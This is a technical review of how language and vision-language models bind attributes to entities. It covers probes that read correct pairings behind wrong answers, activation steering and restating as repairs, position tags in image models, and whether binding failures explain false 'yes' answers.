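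$$p_{e,t} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\sum_{k} \alpha_{e,t,k}\, W_k^{\top} h_t\right), \qquad \alpha_{e,t} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(R_e^{\top} h_t\right)$$

where $W_k$ holds the weights of slot *k* and $R_e$ those of the router. The researchers did not assign jobs to the slots. In training on Qwen3-32B, one slot came to read the traits of the character being described, and another those of the character just before.

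Averaged over all characters and positions, a probe with two slots was 47% accurate, compared with 30% for a probe with one slot and 7% for guessing among the 15 traits. Four slots gave 56%. The average is low because characters mentioned much earlier were hard to read, except for the first one in the list. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct showed a similar jump from one slot to two.

The weights of the two main slots correlated at only 0.11, so the model stores "this character is tall" and "the previous character is tall" along different directions. Traits with similar weights in one slot often had dissimilar weights in the other, which means the second copy isn't simply a rotation of the first.

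The earlier patching test with Alice and Bob showed that the copy of Alice's height at Bob's tokens barely affects whether the model says anyone in the list is tall. Bogdan and Lindsey found the same when they asked the model for the tall character's name. They swapped which of two characters was tall and copied activations from the swapped text into the original. The answer changed when they copied the activations at those two characters' tokens, but not when they copied those at the tokens of later characters.

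The second copy does matter when a question is about neighbours. When the question was who came after Alice, changing the keys at the next character's tokens had more effect than changing the values. This fits the idea that an attention head finds Bob by attending to a token marked "the previous character is Alice". The model seems to detect conflicts between neighbours by combining the two slots in its feed-forward blocks instead, since steering the inputs to those blocks worked and steering keys and values didn't.

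None of this harms the model's answers, because the model can still look up Alice's height at her own tokens. Unused information is not in itself a sign that something went wrong.

Sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" may remove that alternative, because the model seems to store both pairings at "food". Bogdan and Lindsey tested 100 sets of such sentences with four questions each. Guessing would give 50%. They warn that even 75% would not show success, since a model could reach it by storing one pairing per object and guessing the other. Open models, even large ones like Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, often failed this test, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly passed.

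The researchers did not probe the failing models on these sentences, so the errors could be either misperceptions or retrieval failures. They also don't know how the two closed models succeed. Those models might compress each person and verb into a single vector, keep the two pairings in different slots, or move one pairing to the next token. The test required an immediate answer, but a model that can write out its reasoning will often first split the sentence into separate statements, which most models handled almost perfectly.

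### Reading the right pairing behind a wrong answer

Ravulapalli and colleagues studied wrong answers directly. They ran their test of eight entities and obligations on 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, putting 64 random tokens between each list and the question. Each right answer was one word from a pool of 25.

They ran each model three times on 600 lists. They trained probes on a third of the lists, used another third to choose the layer, and measured accuracy on the rest. A model has dozens of layers, and some will do well on any given test by luck, so choosing the best layer on the test lists would have inflated the result.

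On the lists a model got wrong, the probe's accuracy was on average 0.196 above the baseline of 0.125 (95% interval 0.101 to 0.296). The baseline is the chance of guessing the right obligation from the eight in the list. This is a stricter comparison than guessing from the whole pool, which would give 0.04.

The probe's median accuracy on wrong answers was 0.29, with a range from 0.08 in Pythia-410M to 0.65 in OPT-1.3B. The median covers 14 models because the other two made too few mistakes to measure. Qwen2.5-14B, for instance, was wrong about four times in 200. Among the 14, the probe tended to be more accurate on the errors of models that did better on the task, but nobody has tested whether that continues in models that rarely fail.

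The control that changed only the entity in the question tested whether the probes were reading the pairing. A probe that ignored the question would be right one time in eight. The probes beat that rate by 0.371 on average, and they beat it in 15 of the 16 models. The exception was Pythia-410M, which also had no wrong answers with a readable binding. Because this control included the two models that made almost no mistakes, it is better evidence of what the probes read in general than of what they read on wrong answers.

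The result held in a separate implementation on eight more models, with four pairs and no random tokens. When these models answered wrongly, the probe still identified the correct binding 47% to 80% of the time, against a baseline of 25%. The result did not hold when a later instruction replaced one of the pairings, or when a pairing applied only within part of the text. In those cases, the probe's accuracy on Pythia-1.4B's wrong answers was close to guessing.

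### Gating errors and binding errors

Karim and colleagues studied small models that had to remember a pairing across a long stretch of filler. In one task, the text assigns "apple" to KEY1 and later "banana" to KEY2, and the model must give the value of KEY1. In the other, the text assigns several values in turn to the same key, and the model must give the first. In most tests, the filler also repeated a competing word 12 times.

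They separate two ways to fail. In a gating error, the model outputs something that isn't a possible answer, such as a comma. In a binding error, it outputs a possible answer, but the wrong one. Let *z* be the model's score for a token, *C* the set of about 50 candidate words and *V* the right one. Two margins then classify every error:

$$\mathrm{GateGap} = \max_{v \in C} z(v) - \max_{x \notin C} z(x)$$

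$$\mathrm{ValueGap} = z(V) - \max_{v \in C,\, v \neq V} z(v)$$

Suppose the scores are 4 for "apple", 6 for "banana" and 5 for a comma. GateGap is 6 − 5 = 1, so the model outputs a candidate. ValueGap is 4 − 6 = −2, so it outputs the wrong candidate, which is a binding error. The margins depend only on the model's output scores, so they can't show whether the model misperceived the pairing or failed to retrieve it.

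When the filler contained the competing word, binding errors usually outnumbered gating errors. They made up 65% of Qwen2.5-3B's errors on the two-key task with 256 tokens of filler, and 98% of Llama-3.2-3B's with 2,048. But when the filler was a single neutral token repeated 256 times, 79% of Qwen2.5-3B's errors were gating errors.

The researchers then trained a linear probe on the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B and tested it on the binding errors.

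| Task | Filler tokens | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy on binding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20% | 74% |
| Two keys | 512 | 0% | 39% |
| One key, several values | 256 | 7% | 35% |
| One key, several values | 512 | 0% | 12% |

The chance level of about 2%, or one in 50 candidates, is too low a baseline for the 74%. Each two-key text assigns only two values, so a probe that detected the assigned values but not their keys could be right about half the time. The question also always asks for KEY1, which comes first, so a probe could do better still by detecting which value was assigned first, without representing the key at all. Karim and colleagues did not change the question while keeping the text fixed, as Ravulapalli and colleagues did, so their result is weaker evidence of a readable binding than it appears.

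Patching activations from runs with harmless filler into some late attention layers moved the model back towards the right answer, while patching them into some late feed-forward blocks had the opposite effect. No single block restored more than 36% of the lost margin on average, so the errors do not seem to have a single source.

### Does the information reach the output scores?

A readable error does not show that the model had the right answer and lost it just before output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) explains why with a small example. Suppose the right answer is A or B with equal probability. The model always gives A a score of 0, and it gives B a score of −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right. It always answers A, but anyone who sees both scores can always tell which answer is right. On every error, a probe of the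 activations would beat the model's answer, although no information was lost before the scores.

They tested for such a loss in Pythia-1.4B by training one decoder on the final activations and another on the scores for the 25 candidate obligations. On 193 wrong answers, the first decoder was right 14% of the time and the second 18%, and they found no clear difference in a more sensitive comparison. This is weak evidence either way, since picking one of the six listed obligations at random would be right 17% of the time. The decoders were trained on few examples and tested on prompts worded differently from the training prompts.

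The change of wording may itself matter. In other tests of Pythia-1.4B, with consistent wording, probes at better layers found the right obligation in 64% to 95% of the cases where the model answered wrongly. The share of errors that count as readable therefore depends heavily on the set-up, even for one model.

In one set of 272 errors, the probe still identified the right obligation in 225. In 78 of those cases, the model gave that obligation a probability of at least one in six, making it a serious alternative to the wrong answer. In the other 147, the model gave it a lower probability.

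The three studies don't show which pairing a wrong answer depended on. *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (Ootani, 2026) tested this in networks of 6,000 to 10,000 parameters that answered questions such as what shape the object on the right has. One type of question was left out of training. When the networks received each object's features as separate codes, the right answer stayed readable in the activations, but changing the wrong object in the input affected the output more than changing the right one. This is a clear retrieval failure, though in networks far smaller than any language model.

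### Disagreement as a warning of error

If the probe and the model disagree, one of them must be wrong. Ravulapalli and colleagues turned this into a signed disagreement score. If *p* is the probe's confidence in its reading, the score is

$$c = \begin{cases} +p & \text{if the probe and the model agree} \\ -p & \text{if they disagree} \end{cases}$$

For example, if the probe is 80% confident in "physicist", the score is 0.8 when the model answers "physicist" and −0.8 when it answers "nurse". The probe's confidence alone is a poor warning of a wrong answer, because the probe can be right with high confidence while the model is wrong.

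AUROC measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score no better than chance gets 0.5. The signed score's AUROC was 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence, defined as its top answer's lead over the runner-up. The signed score did better in 13 of 16 models. The AUROC of the probe's raw confidence was only 0.003 higher than that of the model's confidence.

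The signed score did not clearly beat entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. The average gain was 0.025, with an interval from −0.025 to 0.078. Computing entropy requires only the output probabilities, so on this task there is little reason to read activations just to find errors. Unlike entropy, the probe also suggests what the answer should have been.

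For six models, the researchers kept the trained probe and changed either the names and obligations, the filler text, or the amount of filler. The signed score still beat the model's confidence in every case, by 0.100 on average. When they made two changes at once, the score did worse than confidence for one model. Training the model further can also make a probe less reliable. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a model through training on coding tasks, and the accuracy of a fixed probe fell from 86% to 71%. Retraining the probe on the updated model raised its accuracy only to 79%.

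Probes that read something more general than a binding have been worse at detecting wrong answers. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise wrong answers to trivia questions in seven models of up to 7 billion parameters. In every model with at least 410 million parameters, the model's own confidence was a better detector than the probes.

### Repair by steering

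Ravulapalli and colleagues also used the probe's reading to change answers. Let *h* be the activation at the last token, $\mu_p$ the average activation for the obligation the probe reads, and $\mu_a$ the average for the one the model answered. The intervention is

$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\mu_p - \mu_a}{\lVert \mu_p - \mu_a \rVert}$$

The method sets α to 0.5, so the added vector is half as long as the activation itself. It adds nothing when the probe and the model agree, and it doesn't require knowing the right answer.

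Over eight models, steering raised accuracy by 0.168 on average, with an interval from 0.066 to 0.280. These tests used six pairs and 256 tokens of filler that resembled code, so the accuracies are not comparable with those in the eight-pair task. The results varied a great deal:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 75% | 67% | 93% |
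| OLMo-2-7B | 49% | 76% | 63% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 42% | 31% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% | 29% | 10% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 90% | 52% | 94% |

Steering also makes some right answers wrong, as the last column shows. When the probe misreads a pairing that the model had answered correctly, steering pushes the model towards an error. Across the eight models, steering preserved between 64% and 97% of right answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost more than a third of its right answers and gained overall only because it had so many wrong answers to correct.

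Random vectors of the same length repaired 2% to 18% of errors, so the direction matters. Steering towards the true answer instead of the probe's reading kept every right answer and repaired at least 94% of the errors in five models, but only 18% in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. At the layer the researchers chose, that model's answer apparently depends little on what they changed, so a better probe would not help.

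Successful steering doesn't prove that the model was trying to use the same information. Pushing the activations from "nurse" towards "physicist" at the last token nearly supplies the answer, and could work even if the model had never bound Laura to anything. Only the choice of target comes from the model, since the probe reads it from the model's activations.

Ravulapalli and Chadha separated these two parts by repeating the experiment at different stages of Pythia-1.4B's training. At step 8,000, steering towards the true answer repaired 239 of 298 errors, but steering towards the probe's reading repaired only 56 and slightly lowered overall accuracy. By the end of training, the two methods repaired 241 and 174 of 271 errors, respectively. The model's answers were therefore easy to steer from early in training, and much of the later improvement may have come from better probe readings. In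 Pythia-6.9B, both kinds of steering improved substantially during training.

The method also needs tuning. When the separate implementation used a fixed layer and strength, steering towards the probe's reading repaired at most 19% of errors in four small models outside the Pythia family.

### Repair by restating

A simpler remedy is to repeat the correct pairing in the text, which Karim and colleagues did every 128 tokens in the filler. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on the two-key task from 0 to 399 out of 400. On a more natural multiple-choice task with 2,048 tokens of filler, it raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 43% to 60% and Gemma-2-9B's from 82% to 100%.

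It failed in one case, the task with several values for one key, where Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct stayed at almost zero with 2,048 tokens of filler. The researchers attribute this to gating errors, since the model no longer produced a candidate word. But its average ValueGap was still negative, so it also tended to favour the wrong candidate.

These results show that a small model can use a pairing that appears close to the question, but not that it had stored the original pairing. Repeating the right answer would help as much if the model had misread the original pairing as if it had failed to retrieve it. The researchers designed two controls, one that inserted an irrelevant statement in the same format and one that inserted the wrong value, but report no results from either.

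In a version that was more informative about the model, Ravulapalli and colleagues restated whatever pairing the probe had read, right or wrong, just before the question. Accuracy rose by 0.205 on average in six models, while restating a wrong pairing in the same format lowered it by 0.096. Since nobody supplied the right answer, the improvement had to come from information in the model's activations. Only OLMo-2-7B-Instruct got worse, falling from 94% to 89%. It had few errors to fix, and the probe's mistakes lowered its accuracy more than the correct readings raised it.

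*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that choose actions from a record of events. Separate tests showed that the models could read the relevant facts and apply the rules to them. One model, SimpleJev-27B, always decided correctly from the facts alone but only 55% of the time from the full record. In tests where models were right about 79% of the time, adding the relevant facts to the end of the record raised accuracy to about 97%. Adding the same amount of irrelevant text lowered it to between 71% and 75%, so the improvement came from the facts rather than the added length.

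### Why other readable errors resisted correction

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that models can make errors even when a probe can read the right answer very well. In *Interpretability without actionability*, they gave models 400 patient messages, 144 of which described a hazard that needed action. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct flagged 45% of the hazards, while a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982.

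The researchers then tried to make the model act on this information. They took the difference between its average activations for hazards it had caught and for hazards it had missed, and added it to the activations while the model responded. The strongest version corrected 19 of 79 misses and broke 4 of 65 correct detections. A version one-tenth as strong corrected five and broke five, which was no better than adding a random direction. They also used a sparse autoencoder to identify 3,695 features associated with hazards, but raising the top 20 changed none of the model's decisions.

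Roy and colleagues had even less success with trivia questions. They steered seven models at six strengths along the direction that separated right from wrong answers, and corrected no errors.

In the binding experiments, Ravulapalli and colleagues steered towards a particular obligation, chosen separately for each question, whereas Roy and colleagues used one direction for every question. A push towards "right answers" doesn't specify which answer is right, so it can correct a wrong city only if the model supplies the right one. Trivia questions also depend on facts that a small model may never have learned in training, while the answer in the binding task is always in the text.

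The clinical study also used one direction, but it only had to move the model from "no hazard" to "hazard", so the lack of a specific answer is a less convincing explanation there. It also measured failure less exactly than the binding studies, which scored a single word. Basu and colleagues searched free-text replies for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed replies that recommended contacting "the patient's healthcare provider". A better search raised the model's measured detection rate from 45% to 73% and cut the apparent gap by about half.

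The probe in the clinical study may also have been detecting the wording of the messages rather than danger. A single doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patients. A probe that only identified that doctor's messages would get an AUROC of about 0.83. The study's probe scored 0.96 at the first layer, where the model has done little processing, so much of its success could reflect wording. In that case, the model would not have represented most of the hazards it missed, and steering would have had less information to use. Ravulapalli and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing entities and obligations at random.

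They did not try their method on either of the other tasks, so we don't know which difference matters most. Two more studies suggest the problem is not limited to trivia and medicine. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes detected when an earlier step of a problem contained a corrupted value. After the value was removed, the probe detected corruption in under 40% of cases, down from at least 96%, but accuracy did not improve to match. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes models that move through a simple grid. A probe could easily read from the activations how settled the model was on an action, but editing those activations did not reliably change what the model did. Replacing part of its written reasoning, or inserting a single suggested action, strongly changed its preferred action.

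## Binding errors in models that read images

Models that read images usually have two parts, a vision encoder and a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector. The language model reads these vectors as tokens, along with the words of the question. The model has to group patches into objects as well as pair colours with shapes, because an object often covers several patches and a picture doesn't introduce its objects one at a time as a sentence does.

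### Why shared features make binding hard

A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue square and a red circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much a list of features leaves open. Let *F* record which features are in a picture, *O* which combinations of them occur as objects, and *Z* the encoder's activations. The information that the activations contain about the objects, beyond what the features explain, is

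$$I(O;Z \mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z)$$

Knowing all seven colours and all seven shapes in a picture still leaves about 48 bits of uncertainty about its objects.

Huang and colleagues then trained probes on DINOv2-Large, a vision encoder, using pictures of 18 coloured shapes. The probes recovered 94% of this extra information from the vectors for all the patches, but only 42% from the single vector that summarises the whole picture.

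*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) reports an even larger gap in another encoder, SigLIP. The probes had to name the colour and shape of one small target among 10 to 50 other objects. A probe scored only if it was right about both the original picture and a copy in which the target had swapped its colour or shape with another object. A probe that read the average of all the patches scored 3.5%, close to the 2.8% expected from guessing, while one that learned which patches to weight most heavily scored 93.5%. In photographs, where the probes had to give the colours of two objects of the same kind, the first probe scored 4% and the second 17%. Even a probe given the location of each object scored only 33%, partly because the colour labels were unreliable.

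Language models usually receive all the image patches, not just a summary, so a wrong answer about a crowded picture doesn't show that the encoder lost the pairing. The language model may have received the pairing and failed to use it.

### Indexing objects by position

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, propose that the language model keeps track of objects by giving each one a tag for its position, which they call a position ID, and using the tag to look up the object's colour and shape. They studied Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model, with pictures of several coloured shapes and a caption that left one out. Given an orange triangle and a purple triangle, for example, the model had to complete "There is an orange triangle and a".

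A later version of the work, Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, covers seven open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and describes three stages. In Qwen2-VL, the attention heads responsible are mostly in these layers:

| Stage | Layers | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Tag retrieval | 12–16 | At the words "orange triangle", retrieve the position tag of the matching patches |
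| Tag selection | 18–19 | At the last token, select the tag of the object that the caption left out |
| Feature retrieval | 20–27 | Use that tag to find the object's patches and retrieve its colour and shape |

The researchers found these heads by patching. For the first stage, they used a second picture in which the two triangles had changed places. They copied head outputs from the words "orange triangle" in that run into the original run. If a head retrieves position tags, the model should now treat the purple triangle as already described and answer "orange". Copying a selection head's output at the last token should have the same effect. For the third stage, the second picture had a pink triangle in place of the purple one, and copying a feature retrieval head's output should make the model answer "pink". If *a* is the original answer, *a\** the predicted one, and *M* and *M\** the model's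 scores before and after patching, the effect of a head is

$$s = \left[M^{*}(a^{*}) - M^{*}(a)\right] - \left[M(a^{*}) - M(a)\right]$$

A more direct test was to change the tags themselves. In the 2025 experiments, the model saw four objects in a square and had to name the colour of one. The researchers took the average difference between the keys of patches at two positions, then added it at one object and subtracted it at the other, much as Feng and Steinhardt had swapped tags in text. In layers 21 to 28, this edit made the model give the other object's colour in 93% to 99% of cases. It was far less effective in earlier layers. In the later study, which used realistic computer-generated scenes with two coloured animals, edits to each of the three stages worked at least 79% of the time in all seven models. These figures are for the edit strength and number of heads that worked best.

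In the Qwen models, the tags mostly represent an object's position relative to the others. An object in the middle of the picture got a different tag depending on whether the other objects were above or below it. The evidence was less clear in the LLaVA models. The tags also seem to have an order. When Assouel and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL to list four objects in a square, it went row by row from the top left every time. This resembles how tags encode the order of mention in text, except that here the order comes from the picture's layout.

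Studies disagree somewhat about where the model stores an object's position. Assouel and colleagues could swap objects by editing only the patches the objects covered. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, replacing only those patches did not reliably change the answer, but also replacing the strips of background around them did. The vision encoder had spread information about each object's position into the nearby background. The results may be compatible, because Assouel and colleagues edited the keys that attention heads use to look objects up, while the other team replaced whole activations and left the original positions readable in the background. When that team removed the encoder's position information, accuracy fell substantially, but the language model computed a weaker substitute in its middle layers.

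### Do weak position tags cause the errors?

Image-reading models make more binding errors when objects share features. Assouel and colleagues compared two sets of pictures, all showing nine objects. The objects in one set combined three colours with three shapes, while each object in the other set had a unique colour and shape. Position was harder to find in the activations when the objects shared features, both where the model retrieves tags and where it selects one.

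To test whether this caused the errors, Assouel and colleagues averaged the outputs of the selection heads from successful trials with distinct objects, separately for each position. They then used these averages to replace the weaker outputs on pictures with shared features.

| Model | Accuracy, distinct objects | Accuracy, shared features | After replacement | Lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
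| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70% | 28% | 32% | 11% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75% | 41% | 52% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91% | 69% | 80% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90% | 51% | 62% | 29% |

In the 2025 version, a similar replacement in Qwen2-VL-7B recovered about half the lost accuracy. With 16 objects, for instance, accuracy fell from 79% when the objects were distinct to 59% when they shared features, and the replacement raised it to 70%.

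Both versions conclude that binding errors trace directly to failures of these mechanisms, which is a stronger claim than the results support. In three of the four models in the table, more than two-thirds of the loss remained. The replacement also gives the model the position of the right object, so it could help even if the error started elsewhere.

*The Dual Mechanisms* reports a repair that doesn't require knowing where the object is. The researchers strengthened every position direction at every patch, then asked the models whether one object in a photograph was left or right of another, or above or below it. This corrected 40% of Gemma-3-4B's errors and 55% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, while random directions corrected 10% and 13%. They chose the strength separately for each question, which inflates the figures, but they report that the gains persisted when they chose the strength using other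 pictures. Because the questions were about where objects were, the result is weaker evidence about errors in assigning colours.

### Interference between objects that share a feature

In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) suggest that shared features weaken the tags because of how models represent the objects. Their main example is a search task in which a model has to say whether a picture contains a green T among other objects, including green Ls and red Ts.

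A model could represent "green T" with a compositional code, which combines a part for green and a part for T. It would reuse those parts for every green object and every T. Or it could use a conjunctive code, with a separate representation for each combination of colour and shape. The two predict different similarities to a green T:

| Object | Compositional code | Conjunctive code |
|---|---|---|
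| Green T | 1 | 1 |
| Green L | ½ | 0 |
| Red T | ½ | 0 |
| Red L | 0 | 0 |

The researchers showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B one object at a time, using 16 combinations of colour and shape and 81 positions, and averaged the activations for each combination. The similarities between these averages correlated at 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one. A perfectly compositional code would also correlate with the conjunctive pattern at about 0.63, because every object is most similar to itself under both patterns, so the second figure is not evidence that the code is partly conjunctive. The compositional pattern also fitted better in LLaVA-1.5-7B (0.83 against 0.56) and Gemma-3-12B (0.62 against 0.46).

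Compositional codes let a model represent new combinations of features, but they make searching harder. Suppose an attention head searches for a green T by counting how many features each object shares with it. The green T scores 2, a green L or a red T scores 1, and a red L scores 0. In a picture with one green T, 33 objects that share one feature with it and 16 that share none, softmax would give the green T about 7% of the attention and the 33 similar objects about 79%. The head would mostly retrieve information about the wrong objects, even though the green T had the highest score.

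Haputhanthri and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-VL's attention on pictures with this mix of objects. Attention was higher on distractors that shared a feature with the target than on those that shared none. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they did not test whether changing the codes would remove the errors.

### Handling one object at a time

If the interference comes from processing many objects at once, handling them one by one should help. Haputhanthri and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 search pictures, training one to answer immediately and the other to list each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering. Both were almost perfect on pictures with one target. When the pictures had more targets, which should make the search easier, only the version that listed the objects stayed accurate.

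Counting gave a similar result. After training on pictures with up to 10 objects, the version that pointed could also count 11 to 15, while the other version's accuracy fell to 0% at the larger numbers. On photographs, both versions struggled even with counts they had seen in training, although pointing still helped with larger counts. Writing dots instead of coordinates worked less well, so the extra writing alone doesn't explain the improvement.

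Pointing also changes where the model attends. Molmo-7B, an open model trained to point, attended to each object in turn as it wrote that object's coordinates. When the researchers replaced its attention pattern for one object with the pattern for a second, it became more likely to write the second object's coordinates.

However, the fine-tuning results don't isolate binding. A model that fails when a task becomes easier has probably learned a shortcut from its training pictures, and Haputhanthri and colleagues explain the failure the same way. After Qwen2.5-VL learned to point, its attention shifted from the distractors towards the target, which is better evidence of reduced interference.

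### Answers taken from a neighbouring object

Models also make binding errors when they read photographs of several objects of the same kind, such as a row of cars. For *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 524 images containing groups of three to six such objects and asked seven models 9,580 questions about the objects' colours and positions. They counted a wrong answer as misbinding if it was true of another object in the group, and separately counted answers that were true of no object in the group.

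| Model | Correct | Misbinding | True of no object in the group | Misbinding from an adjacent object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76% | 14% | 7% | 83% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 14% | 7% | 85% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54% | 34% | 8% | 79% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 72% | 19% | 7% | 77% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 71% | 19% | 7% | 81% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80% | 6% | 10% | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 82% | 9% | 8% | 85% |

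The first three columns of figures are shares of all questions, and the last is a share of the misbindings. The misbinding rate averaged 20% in the five open models and 8% in the two commercial ones, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Qwen3-VL-Plus. A test that only checks whether the objects and colours in an answer appear in the picture would miss these errors.

The high share of adjacent objects among the wrong answers, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that neighbours compete, overstates the effect. Most groups had only three objects, so the middle one could be confused only with a neighbour. A model that picked a wrong object at random would pick an adjacent one about 60% of the time. About a quarter of the questions also mentioned a neighbour, as in "What colour is the car to the right of the red car?", so a model that just repeated "red" would be counted as choosing an adjacent object. The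 remaining effect may still reflect blurred positions, like the confusion between neighbours in long lists of text, but the study didn't examine activations.

The misbinding rates also need a baseline, because a wrong answer can match another object by chance. If a model is asked where the red car is, almost any wrong position it gives will belong to another car. For questions about colour, the researchers cropped the picture closely around the target. This reduced LLaVA-1.5's misbinding from 34% to 15% and MiniCPM-V's from 22% to 11%, which suggests that the other objects caused many of their errors. But all seven models still gave another group member's colour for 9% to 16% of the cropped pictures. Some crops included part of a neighbour, and other answers may have been mistakes about the target's own colour that happened to match another object's. Gemini's rate rose from 7% to 9%, so its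 errors on the full pictures are weak evidence of confusion between objects.

Asking the open models to list every object and its colour before answering reduced InternVL3's misbinding from 14% to 10% and slightly improved its accuracy, but it lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 23 percentage points. Handling objects one at a time may therefore depend on training, as it did in the pointing experiments.

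### Comparison with illusory conjunctions

Binding errors in these models resemble the illusory conjunctions that Treisman and Schmidt found in people. Attending to one object at a time can reduce both kinds of error. Haputhanthri and colleagues draw on a theory that attributes both to compositional codes.

The comparison is weaker regarding where the error arises. Treisman thought that her observers misperceived the combinations, actually seeing the wrong ones. Vision encoders seem to keep most pairings in their patches, and the experiments on position tags suggest that the language model has trouble finding the right patch, which would make many of its errors retrieval failures. However, none of these studies checked whether the encoder had kept the right pairing in the pictures that the full model got wrong.

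Treisman and Schmidt had to rush and distract people to produce binding errors, but the models made them with the whole picture available throughout. Some of these errors were on clear photographs of three cars that a person with time to look would rarely get wrong.

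## Whether binding failures explain false affirmations

If a model gives Greg's job, nurse, when asked what Laura does, it may also say "yes" to "Is Laura a nurse?" Binding failures could therefore explain some false affirmations. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for image-reading models, suggests that a model shown a red cube and a blue sphere might accept the caption "a blue cube and a red sphere" because it has identified the colors and shapes but not which go together.

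Set out in full, the argument is:

1. Models detect that an attribute is present more reliably than they detect whose it is.
2. A model can answer a yes/no question from presence alone, by checking whether the parts of the question match the input.
3. When binding fails, the model falls back on this check.
4. So it says "yes" to swapped pairs, and says it confidently because every part matches.

Studies of image-reading models provide decent evidence for the first premise. In *Auto-Comp* (2026), top models did well on pictures of a single object, where the wrong captions named a different object or colour. Their performance fell sharply on complex pictures where they had to work out which attribute went with which object. Chodavarapu reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B was right 82% to 87% of the time about whether an object was in a picture, but close to chance when asked where one object was relative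 to another. The harder questions in both studies also involved more than binding, so the gap only partly measures binding.

The second premise is true of many questions. For example, "Is Laura a nurse?" contains a name and a job that both appear in the passage. For some questions, the presence of an attribute is enough to determine the answer, as when Bogdan and Lindsey asked whether anyone in a list was tall.

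The binding-failure explanation is weakest in accounting for a model's confidence. If a text describes two people with different jobs, knowing only that Laura and the job of nurse both appear in it gives "Laura is a nurse" a probability of one half. With five people and five jobs, the probability is one fifth. A well-calibrated model relying only on this information would be unsure. To be confident, it would have to treat a match with the statement's parts as a match with the whole statement.

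A retrieval failure explains the model's confidence more easily. If the model is asked whether Laura is a nurse and retrieves Greg's job instead of hers, "nurse" matches the question. This is also a binding failure, but it differs in that the model should then deny that Laura is a physicist.

### Predictions that separate the explanations

Other explanations don't involve binding. The model might lean towards "yes" in general, rely on what is familiar from its training text, or give the answer the user seems to want. A few more questions about the same two sentences would help distinguish these explanations.

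| Explanation | "Is Laura a nurse?" | "Is Laura a pilot?" | "Is Laura a physicist?" | "What is Laura's job?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on presence | Yes | No | Yes | Either job |
| Retrieving Greg's job | Yes | No | No | Nurse |
| General lean to "yes" | "Yes" too often | "Yes" too often | Yes | Physicist |
| Familiarity | "Yes" if the job seems typical | "Yes" if the job seems typical | "Yes" if the job seems typical | Leans to the more typical job |
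| Agreement with the user | "Yes" if the user seems to expect it | "Yes" if the user seems to expect it | "No" if the user seems to expect it | Depends on the user's hints |

The binding explanation also predicts more false affirmations as entities multiply if the model matches on presence, because every failure to bind can then produce a "yes". It doesn't necessarily predict this for wrong retrieval. Suppose a model retrieves the wrong job 20% of the time with two people and 40% of the time with five. With two people, the wrong job is always Greg's job, nurse, so the model says "yes" to "Is Laura a nurse?" 20% of the time. With five, if the errors are spread evenly over the four other jobs, the model retrieves "nurse" only 10% of the time, so false affirmations to any one such question halve even though retrieval errors double.

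### Swapped and absent attributes

*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) makes the distinction precise for models that score how well a caption fits a picture. One kind of wrong caption replaces an object or attribute with one that isn't in the scene. Another swaps two attributes, so the right and wrong captions contain the same words. A model that checked only whether the objects and attributes in a caption were present in the picture would reject the first kind and accept the second. SugarCrepe, an existing set of tests, includes both kinds.

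Xu and colleagues collected photographs of similar objects, which allow a rougher comparison. Misbinding made up 57% to 75% of the open models' errors but only 29% of Gemini-3.5-Flash's, so swapped attributes may be a smaller part of the problem in some stronger models. More than a third of the questions had the form "Is the middle car red?", the kind the argument is about, but Xu and colleagues don't report separate results for them.

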